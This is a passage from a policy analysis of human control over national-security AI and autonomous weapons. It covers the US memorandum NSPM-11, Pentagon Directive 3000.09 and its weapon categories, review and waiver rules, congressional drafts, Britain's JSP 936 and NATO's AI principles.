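| Forbidden uses | Nine, including final immigration decisions | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Human involvement | Consideration or oversight of high-impact decisions, with clear accountability | Controllable systems and accountable leaders |
| Training | On the specific system and on automation bias | A general curriculum, due within 120 days |
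| Testing | Realistic tests before use, plus independent evaluation where practicable | Rigorous testing, with standard methods due within 120 days |
| Nuclear decisions | A human stays in the loop | Not mentioned |
| Public reports | Yearly waiver totals and privacy reports | None required |

"Controllability" is the closest thing in NSPM-11 to a human-oversight duty. The memorandum defines it as being able to monitor how a system runs and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed". For the terrorism model, a supervisor who could see the monthly total and pause the software would satisfy this definition. That is a human on the loop at most. The agency could still send border officers after 300 people based only on the model's output, without anyone reading a suspect's file. The definition also doesn't specify that a person does the monitoring, so another program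 might qualify.

### Contracts and off-switches

NSPM-11 orders national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The order also covers subcontractors. Agencies can terminate a contract *for default*, which means the vendor failed to perform and may owe the government money, or *for convenience*, which doesn't require any fault and usually means the government must pay for work already done. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year for national security reasons, and must personally report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

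It isn't clear which vendors this covers. Many people took it as a response to Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use. To apply it to such a refusal, an agency would have to argue that turning down a contract term obstructs the policy of rapid adoption, since the vendor hasn't disabled anything. Read literally, the order could also apply to a company that repeatedly helps an agency carry out unlawful surveillance, though the agency would then be punishing the company for helping it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that the pillars will become contract requirements, which might settle the question.

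The rule against vendors disabling systems concerns what a company can do, whatever it intends. A remote off-switch would be a problem even if the vendor had never used it. This favours models that run on the government's own computers, because a company that hosts a model on its servers can nearly always turn it off.

Keeping the off-switch in government hands makes sense for human control, since a commander should not lose a system mid-operation because its vendor decided to disable it. But the vendor may be the first to discover a dangerous fault. If the maker of the terrorism model found that its latest update confused people with similar names, it would have to persuade the agency to act while border officers kept stopping the wrong travellers. NSPM-11 does not require the vendor to warn the agency immediately or the agency to respond, though these duties would reduce the risk.

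### The missing replacement

The White House gave the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, a body of officials from across government, 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems. A classified annex was due by the same deadline, 3 September 2026. There is no public sign that either document exists. This is weak evidence that the annex is missing, because the government could issue a secret document without announcing it. The policy could also be secret, but the civilian policy it is modelled on, M-25-21, is public. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Trump re-established the committee only that June, which may have caused a delay.

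The new policy is supposed to be as consistent with M-25-21 as is "appropriate". If the drafters follow that closely, operator training and "suitable" human oversight would return for high-impact uses. For now, the human-oversight duties in public documents are fairly thin:

- NSPM-11's requirements for controllable systems and accountable leaders
- Directive 3000.09, for weapons, which NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite
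- the policy on nuclear decisions in section 1638

Agencies may also still have internal rules from the Biden years, since NSPM-11 requires them to update their policies only after the new guidance is issued. But the rules on casualty estimates, final immigration decisions and warnings on AI-written intelligence no longer appear in any public government-wide policy for these systems.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a steering committee that Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to set up. The committee must report by 31 January 2027 on advanced AI, including guardrails to "maintain appropriate human decision-making". As of 30 June, no public material showed whether the department had set it up. Congress has given another team until June 2027 to write a standard way of assessing AI models. The department must then assess its major systems, defined as those with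 at least 500 users a year, by January 2028. A targeting model used by 40 specialists might therefore escape the required assessment, although its mistakes could be far worse than those of an office chatbot with 50,000 users.

### Did the 2024 rules slow agencies down?

The administration argues that its predecessors delayed AI with "undue bureaucracy" and fostered dependence on single vendors, while rivals moved ahead with little concern for human oversight. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* adds that NSM-25 burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". Giovanni Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the new memorandum's plans for updated military policies and more technical staff. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, he called the memorandum a way to modernize defence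 and intelligence institutions.

The framework built in some delay, because an impact assessment, a realistic test and an independent evaluation all take time, and a unit under attack may need a tool next week. But according to the fact sheet, eight leading AI companies agreed in May 2026, a month before the repeal, to put their products on the Pentagon's classified networks. The framework evidently didn't prevent those agreements, though perhaps officials were already paying it little attention. In January, Hegseth had told the department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Basumallik and colleagues note.

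The single-vendor argument is a weaker reason to repeal the framework, which didn't tell agencies to rely on one supplier. At most, an agency that had finished the paperwork for one model had less reason to repeat it for a second. The White House could have required agencies to use several suppliers and kept the safeguards.

Critics object mainly to the loss of specific duties. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, noted that NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the old framework's list of prohibited uses and minimum practices. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also criticizes the references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the country. A memorandum can't remove those protections, but an analyst might take the wording as permission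 to be less careful with a green-card holder's records. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) found the commitments on civil liberties unusually clear but found no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce them.

Two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, were more positive in their separate assessments of the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thought the memorandum treated speed and safeguards as joint requirements but left open whether companies, the executive, courts or Congress should set the limits on use. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change" because both presidents made humans accountable for military AI. His main doubt was whether anyone would trust the Trump White House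 to carry out the policy.

Horowitz is right about the principle, but I think he understates what the repeal removed. Both policies make a commander answerable if the terrorism model ruins an innocent person's life, and both call for testing and training. But only the 2024 framework required the agency to weigh the model's benefits against its risks before using it, train analysts on how that particular model fails, and take steps against automation bias. Accountability after the fact also depends on somebody discovering the error, which is much less likely when the system is secret and the victim never learns why border officers keep stopping them.

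Both men want Congress involved, and Nguyen wants it to write the memorandum's main elements into law. The Senate's draft would restore part of one old prohibition by banning the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association considers the draft's surveillance protections less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to put safeguards in the final version (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

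## Human judgment over autonomous weapons in US defence policy

With the 2024 framework gone, the main public American rule on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued on 25 January 2023. The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human operator in the loop. It allows weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, though most of them need approval from senior officials. In June 2026 a defence official nonetheless told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

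The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, people inside the Defense Department also mistakenly believe there is a ban. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported.

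### Three kinds of weapon

The Department of Defense sorts weapons by what the operator decides, however sophisticated the technology is.

An *autonomous* weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Selecting a target means identifying the object or group to attack.

An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, an arrangement known as "human on the loop".

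A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It can still perform other tasks without the operator, such as tracking and ranking targets, timing the shot and steering itself to impact.

A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who selects six tanks on a road is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while an operator who tells a drone to attack any tank of a given model in the valley is using an autonomous weapon.

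The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones or systems that aren't weapons. The last exclusion probably covers software that only recommends targets to a person, even if the person accepts nearly every recommendation.

### What "appropriate" judgment requires

According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment over the use of force means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

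Suppose an officer learns from that morning's reconnaissance that enemy tanks are in a valley and the civilians have left. She knows which vehicles her munitions tend to mistake for tanks. She limits the munitions to an area of 12 square kilometres and a period of 40 minutes, then launches them. Nobody approves the individual strikes. She used her judgment to choose the weapon, the place and the time limit, and to decide that the remaining risk was acceptable. If a farmer drives a tractor into the valley after 25 minutes, a munition could attack it without anyone looking at it first.

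This could satisfy the directive if senior officials have approved the munition. The directive is also meant to ensure that the officer's judgment is informed. The military service that owns the weapon must certify that its operators are suitably trained. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input.

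### Four weapons classified

A pilot finds an enemy ship on radar and fires a homing missile whose seeker switches on near the end of its flight. The missile is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the ship. The directive relies on firing procedures to make it likely that the seeker will find only that ship. If the missile flies 90 kilometres at 300 metres a second, it takes five minutes to arrive, and a ferry moving at 10 metres a second could travel three kilometres in that time. Firing near a ferry route therefore takes much more care than firing over open sea, but the missile is classed as semi-autonomous in both cases.

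In automatic mode, a ship's close-in defence gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It detects incoming missiles and shoots at them while a sailor watches. A missile detected 15 kilometres away and moving at 300 metres a second arrives in 50 seconds. A sailor might have time to approve one shot, but not 20. The directive exempts such guns from senior review when they defend a crewed ship against sudden or overwhelming attacks and the targets are *materiel*, meaning equipment. A speedboat with people aboard is a harder case because firing at the boat also means firing at them.

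A loitering munition that picks targets within an area circles until its sensors find something that matches its instructions. It is autonomous and needs senior review. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s, arguably fits the definition, according to Just Security.

Just Security also describes a borderline case. A brigade sends a drone swarm after a particular tank formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The operator selected that formation, but if the swarm now searches for individual tanks that may have belonged to it, the swarm is arguably selecting targets itself. The best reading is that the swarm should ask the operator again, and stop if jamming makes that impossible.

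Policy restricts some drones that could act alone, such as Anduril's Altius, whose operator reportedly makes the final decision to attack. Such a drone can meet the definitions of both "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous", which conflict here because the first depends on what a weapon can do and the second on how people intend to use it.

The exemptions mostly resolve the conflict. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode intended for autonomous use. If the military buys a drone with a self-directed mode that it means to use in a future war, officials must review the drone now, even if current orders require a person to approve every attack. If nobody intends to use that mode, the drone is exempt, but commanders can't start using it autonomously without approval. A software lock would make this restriction firmer, because a unit under fire can disobey an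 order by pressing a button to turn the mode on.

| Weapon | What the operator chooses | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | The target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's defence gun | When to turn on automatic mode, and whether to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not for defending a crewed ship against missiles |
| Loitering munition | The area, time and type of target | Autonomous | Yes |
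| Restricted drone | Each target, under current policy | Depends on its intended modes | Yes, if it has an intended autonomous mode |

### The two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon that isn't exempt needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

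| Subject | What they verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Controls, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed it |
| Limits on attacks | The weapon is designed to stay within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask | Operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
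| Failures | The design minimizes their likelihood and consequences | Safety measures are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the review |

The first review must also confirm that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Here, "minimizing" failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. The directive sets no number for what is acceptable.

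Early research needs no approval, because formal development starts only after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design. Gradual changes to an approved weapon may also escape review. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets become "substantially" different from what officials approved. If a contractor retrained the target-recognition model every two weeks, no single update might be substantial, but after a year the weapon could behave quite differently from the approved version. The directive requires further testing after changes, so testers might notice, but it doesn't specify how much accumulated change requires new approval.

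### Exemptions and waivers

Four groups of weapons don't need the senior reviews:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or overwhelming attacks by materiel targets
3. operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels from materiel targets
4. autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of jamming

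The third exemption is broader than the second in one respect, since it doesn't require the attack to be sudden or overwhelming. An uncrewed patrol boat could therefore carry an automatic gun for use against slow threats without the senior officials having to review it.

An exempt weapon must still go through testing and legal review, and its design must allow appropriate human judgment. The department's purchasing rules are supposed to make officials document why a weapon is exempt. This resembles the civilian finding that a tool isn't high-impact, except that the department doesn't have to publish a summary.

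For a weapon that isn't exempt, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define that phrase or limit how long a waiver lasts. Unlike the 2012 version, it doesn't expressly bar waiving legal review, but a separate provision that the waiver doesn't affect still requires the military services to have lawyers review the weapon. The duties to test the weapon and design it for human judgment also still apply, but three senior officials no longer have to confirm that they have been met.

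### What Congress and the public find out

Congress has added a reporting duty in each of the last three annual defence acts:

- **2024 act, section 251:** the department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and explain why it made the change.
- **2025 act, section 1066:** it must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver.
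- **2026 act, section 1061:** it must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last.

The waiver notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. Members of Congress can discuss an unclassified notice more easily, but the department doesn't have to publish it. Congress may also learn of a waiver only after the fighting that prompted it has ended. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring another notice whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration, since an open-ended waiver could otherwise continue for years without Congress reviewing it again.

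None of these duties clearly covers the decision to classify a weapon as semi-autonomous, which is the decision most likely to avoid review. A weapon classified this way needs no waiver, so there is no waiver notice, and an annual report on autonomous weapons may not cover it either.

The public knows very little about which weapons have gone through review. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss the subject, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). They still said little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). No approval or waiver of a named weapon appears to be public.

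Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no reports to the contrary. The directive sets out how officials approve such weapons, so it doesn't show whether they have approved any. The department hasn't directly denied using them, and it is reportedly working on autonomous armed jet skis under the name Project Whiplash.

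### The update due in September 2026

NSPM-11 ordered an update by 3 September and annual reviews after that. As of early December, there is no public sign of the update, so the 2023 version is the latest one publicly available. The department may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. If it did issue one, it must brief the defence committees, but it could do so in private.

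Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June to question the schedule. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident by tampering with a hastily fielded system. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. NOTUS reported that he had received no reply about a week after sending the letter.

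Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had already concluded from the dispute with Anthropic that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. Horowitz was less worried, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that don't hit their own troops but a weaker interest in protecting foreign civilians, which is a good reason to keep the finding about risks to non-targets in any new version.

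Others want the directive to cover more. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones can be an autonomous weapon even if each drone only follows orders. If officials review only the drones, they miss the software that chooses the targets. The directive's definition arguably covers this software already, since it depends on selecting and engaging targets, but an explicit rule would make it harder to argue that the software isn't a weapon.

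### Two versions of the 2027 defence bill

The House and Senate armed services committees addressed the directive in their drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The House committee approved its version on 5 June, a few days before the Senate committee finished its own.

| | House draft | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Orders the Pentagon to update the directive within a year of enactment | Writes the review process and detailed requirements into law |
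| Human role | Procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and ends each use of force | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Targeting and planning software | The updated policy must cover it | Attack planning with AI must include appropriate human judgment |

The House draft would extend the policy to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The policy would then cover the officer who approves a computer-generated list of targets, a role the current directive largely leaves out, though the Pentagon would write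 the details.

Under the Senate draft, operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. Its testing office would check that weapons work as expected, but the Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

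The Senate draft should address waivers directly, because as written it leaves unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant them. Its requirement for supervision and manual control is also hard to apply to a loitering munition that has lost its radio link. Read strictly, the requirement could rule out the weapons that the current directive lets senior officials approve. Congress should either state openly that it wants that result or specify when an automatic shutdown is enough.

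The bill isn't law yet. It reached the Senate's calendar on 15 June, according to the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), but stalled there in July, and no agreed version appears to have passed since. On 30 November the Pentagon was still making plans in case legislation for its new Autonomous Warfare Command did not arrive, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Senate draft would permit a similar command, according to Field (2026) in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, though the Arms Control Association reads it as requiring one.

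### Can anyone breach a flexible standard?

The ship's gun is the best example in favour of flexibility. If a person had to approve every shot, the crew would be almost defenceless against a large missile attack. The targets are also machines over the sea, where few bystanders are likely to be in the line of fire.

Lost communications are a reason for flexibility on land too. Most drones depend on a constant link to an operator and fall or drift off course without it, according to CSIS. A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike also takes three to six people per drone. However, a weapon can often cope with jamming without choosing its own target. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with drones that could continue after losing their signal, but operators had picked the final target groups. Choosing targets in advance works well for parked aircraft but badly for tanks that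 move after the link fails.

The US government's third argument, made in a 2018 paper, is that automated identification and tracking can make strikes on military targets more accurate and less harmful to civilians. This is plausible when the target is correct, but accuracy doesn't help when the target itself is a mistake. Early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date, according to NOTUS. A more accurate weapon would still have hit the school. Human approval would have helped only if the person had checked the records, so requiring a person to approve each attack isn't a complete answer either.

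Critics of the standard object that nobody can breach a duty to use "appropriate" judgment if the term is undefined. The vagueness is deliberate, as American diplomats explained at the United Nations in 2016, and the Senate draft would put the same undefined phrase into law. Suppose one officer sends ten munitions into four square kilometres for 20 minutes, based on fresh reconnaissance, and another sends 200 into 900 square kilometres for 12 hours, based on day-old reconnaissance. The second launch looks reckless, but an inspector couldn't point to any limit in the directive that it exceeded. The second officer could reply that jamming and a fast-moving enemy made this level of judgment appropriate.

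The objection goes too far if it means the whole directive is unenforceable. Fielding a loitering munition without the required signatures or a waiver is a clear breach, and so is using a semi-autonomous missile against any tank it happens to find. The law of war also binds the second officer, whatever "appropriate" means. But only the military and a few members of Congress can notice these breaches.

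The department could keep the general standard flexible and still set firm limits for each weapon. When senior officials approve a loitering munition, they could specify the maximum area, flight time and age of the reconnaissance, as well as the permitted kinds of target. The second officer would then know before launch whether the plan was allowed, and an investigator could check afterwards using the targeting records in the Senate draft. Some limits would prove too tight in a real war, and a commander could then ask the deputy secretary for an exception. If the department treated the exception as a waiver of the directive, Congress would hear about it within 30 days.

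## Human involvement in British and NATO defence policy

Britain's standard for human control of weapons is about as flexible as the American one. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. Since November 2024, departmental rules known as JSP 936 have set out how project teams should apply the standard. The rules also cover surveillance and planning software. NATO's principles are looser, and each member applies them for itself.

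### What the 2022 policy allows

The ministry recognises two kinds of human involvement. A person can supervise the weapon in real time or control it beforehand by setting its "operational parameters", such as where and for how long it may search. The ministry argued that constant supervision can be an unnecessary constraint. For example, it said, a ship facing hypersonic weapons may need defences that open fire faster than a person could react.

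An annex states that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". This promise is narrower than it sounds, because the ministry objects to weapons that work without context-appropriate human involvement, and an officer who sets the search area may be involved enough. A loitering munition that chooses its own targets inside that area is autonomous under the US directive, but Britain could arguably own one without breaking its promise.

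In *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, published by the campaign group Article 36, British campaigners thought it significant that the government accepted a line machines should not cross, but complained of a lack of detail. The group's managing director, Richard Moyes, sat on the ministry's AI ethics panel, but the ministry had not involved the panel in its policy on autonomous weapons. That September, a member of the House of Lords asked how officers would get guidance on which weapons and uses were acceptable (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022).

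### A targeting aid under JSP 936

The fullest guidance came two years later in Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It binds the ministry's staff only where it uses the word "must", while "should" marks recommended practice. The ministry declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it thinks compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does.

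Suppose the Army wants software that searches drone video for vehicles and ranks them by how likely they are to be enemy rocket launchers. An analyst checks the top of the list and passes possible targets to a commander, who decides whether to strike. The software does not fire weapons, but JSP 936 still applies because it explicitly covers object recognition for surveillance.

**Design.** The team takes legal advice, assesses the ethical risks and identifies everyone the software could affect, including civilians and the people the Army might attack. It must then produce two things that bear directly on human involvement:

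- an analysis of which tasks go to people and which to software, showing that humans stay accountable for the system's effects and in control of them
- a statement of where context-appropriate human involvement happens and who is ultimately responsible, for every agreed use

If the Army later wants the rankings to steer an armed drone, the team has to re-examine how people exercise control.

The statement could read only "an analyst reviews all outputs". A useful one would specify that the analyst watches the original video, compares it with a second source and can reject a target without asking anyone. JSP 936 doesn't require that much detail, but it recommends that teams identify other sources of information, which would help them judge how heavily the software will influence the operator.

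**Sign-off.** The team rates the ethical risk by its likelihood and impact, and the rating determines who must approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, here the Army, which can delegate the decision |

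AI used "in kinetic effects" (the use of physical force) gets special attention, and the team must refer it to the ministry's AI policy unit if the risk is high enough. It is unclear whether the term covers software that only ranks targets.

The rating has a weakness similar to the one in Canada's scoring system. The team rates the *residual* risk, which assumes that safeguards are in place and working, and one of those safeguards is the analyst. Suppose the software puts a civilian vehicle at the top of the list in 40 of every 1,000 rankings. If the team assumes that the analyst catches 95 per cent of these mistakes, it will expect two to get through, but if she catches only half, 20 will. By overestimating how many she catches, the team could therefore send the project to a more junior approver, who would have less reason to question the estimate. I would want the team to measure her performance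 before rating the risk.

**Testing and training.** The team must define the conditions in which the software works acceptably and show that it behaves safely outside them. This will matter more now that an August 2026 agreement lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*). A model trained to spot launchers in Ukrainian fields may do badly in a desert or with a different camera.

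Analysts also need training that goes beyond how to operate the software. The ministry wants them to practise with difficult cases so that they learn when to trust it. For the ranking aid, training could include some videos where the top-ranked "launcher" is a lorry carrying pipes.

Once the software is in use, the Army must monitor its performance "at an appropriate rate" and withdraw it if it behaves outside acceptable limits. If it began ranking ambulances as launchers, the Army could not just warn analysts and keep using it. But the most relevant human check is only a recommendation. Where AI supports important or risky decisions, a subject expert "should" make additional checks on its output.

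Teams that can't meet a requirement can also adapt it, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. The ministry's cover note describes much of JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

### Progress since 2024

Each part of the Ministry of Defence now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure suitable checks exist and supplies a yearly assurance statement backed by evidence. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with such an officer, from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. These officers don't test or certify systems themselves, so the Army's officer could report that a good process exists without knowing whether the ranking aid works.

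In October 2025, the ministry described its progress as "formative". Just over half of the organisations, perhaps more, had introduced training and guidance on AI ethics, and all of them reported difficulty finding qualified people. This is a serious problem for a system that depends on local judgment, because an Army team without an AI specialist may not know what to ask its supplier.

Outside analysts found similar gaps in 2026. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying JSP 936. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that the duty to monitor "at an appropriate rate", which could mean hourly or yearly, has not yet become concrete contract terms. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

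The method teams are supposed to use to score ethical risk is in Part 2 of JSP 936, which is unavailable to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a set of AI ethics cards for defence teams. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due around November 2026. The 2024 version still appears to be the latest public one.

### The argument over a definition

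In its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems concluded that the government's practice had fallen short of its promise to be ambitious, safe and responsible. The committee also criticised the government for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon, and suggested separate definitions for fully and partially autonomous ones.

In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, the UK Government declined to adopt a definition. The Ministry of Defence had already argued in its 2022 policy that countries would struggle to agree on what full or partial autonomy means, and that new technology could make any agreed approach redundant.

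That is a better argument against a detailed technical definition than against any definition. The US definition has lasted since 2012 despite some awkward borderline cases. Without something similar, Parliament can't easily test the claim that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons. The ministry could have started from JSP 936, which describes an autonomous *system* as one that can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight, though a person may still be overseeing it.

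Rising spending has made the question more pressing. According to Cole and Wilkinson, the Defence Investment Plan, published in summer 2026, allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. They want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Such records would also help the Army find out whether its ranking aid was picking the wrong vehicles.

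Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that Britain has changed its prime minister and had three defence secretaries since the start of the summer. No minister appears to have changed the standard for human involvement. On 30 November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The announcement, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is about advanced AI that could improve itself and does not mention weapons. Burnham wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. A sailor can't step in when a ship's defences fire within a fraction of a second, so the principle is consistent with existing weapons policy only if setting the limits beforehand counts as control.

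### What NATO asks of its members

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability is the closest to a human-authorization requirement. It calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it does not require a person to approve each target.

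NATO kept these principles when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024 in response to the spread of generative AI. The revised strategy called for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI. Members are supposed to apply the principles from a system's development through its use, and to make their systems work together.

NATO has little power to make its members comply. They buy and command their own weapons, the alliance decides by consensus, and no NATO inspector can order the British Army to withdraw a targeting aid. NATO can influence members through shared standards, because allies may refuse to connect to a system they don't trust. When the UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI.

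This arrangement would have limits in a joint headquarters. If the Army adopts an ally's ranking software, its Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that the software meets British policy. When Britain shares its own software, the officer "should" check, as far as possible, that the ally will use it in line with that policy, but doesn't have to. If the ally sends only a target's coordinates, the British commander may never learn that software chose the target. JSP 936 requires British staff to label products made with AI, but it can't bind the ally's staff.

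### "Meaningful human control"

Many states and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which Article 36 introduced in 2013. The phrase has no agreed legal definition, but its supporters generally use it to mean that people understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee what the weapon will do, and can limit or stop it in time.

In JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence says its policy rests on meaningful human control "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement", which makes involvement the means of achieving control. However, its 2025 report emphasises the human "as the accountable actor", which is a weaker idea. A commander who had ten seconds to consider a strike can be accountable for it, but it would be hard to say that she had meaningful control over it.

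Britain also differs from many of the phrase's supporters on how to put it into practice. The 2022 policy favours international norms and codes of conduct. In October 2026 a Foreign Office minister told Parliament about work with other countries on "practical risk-reduction measures" but did not mention a treaty (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Most states favoured a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The talks work by consensus, and the countries did not commit to binding rules.

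### Can context justify anything?

Critics of the British standard worry that a team can call almost any level of human involvement appropriate by pointing to the circumstances. The ministry replies that no single level would suit every system. A rule loose enough for a ship under hypersonic attack would be far too loose for a commander with six hours to plan an attack on a parked convoy. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper on ministry-sponsored research, also notes that both the form of human involvement and the reason for it vary between uses.

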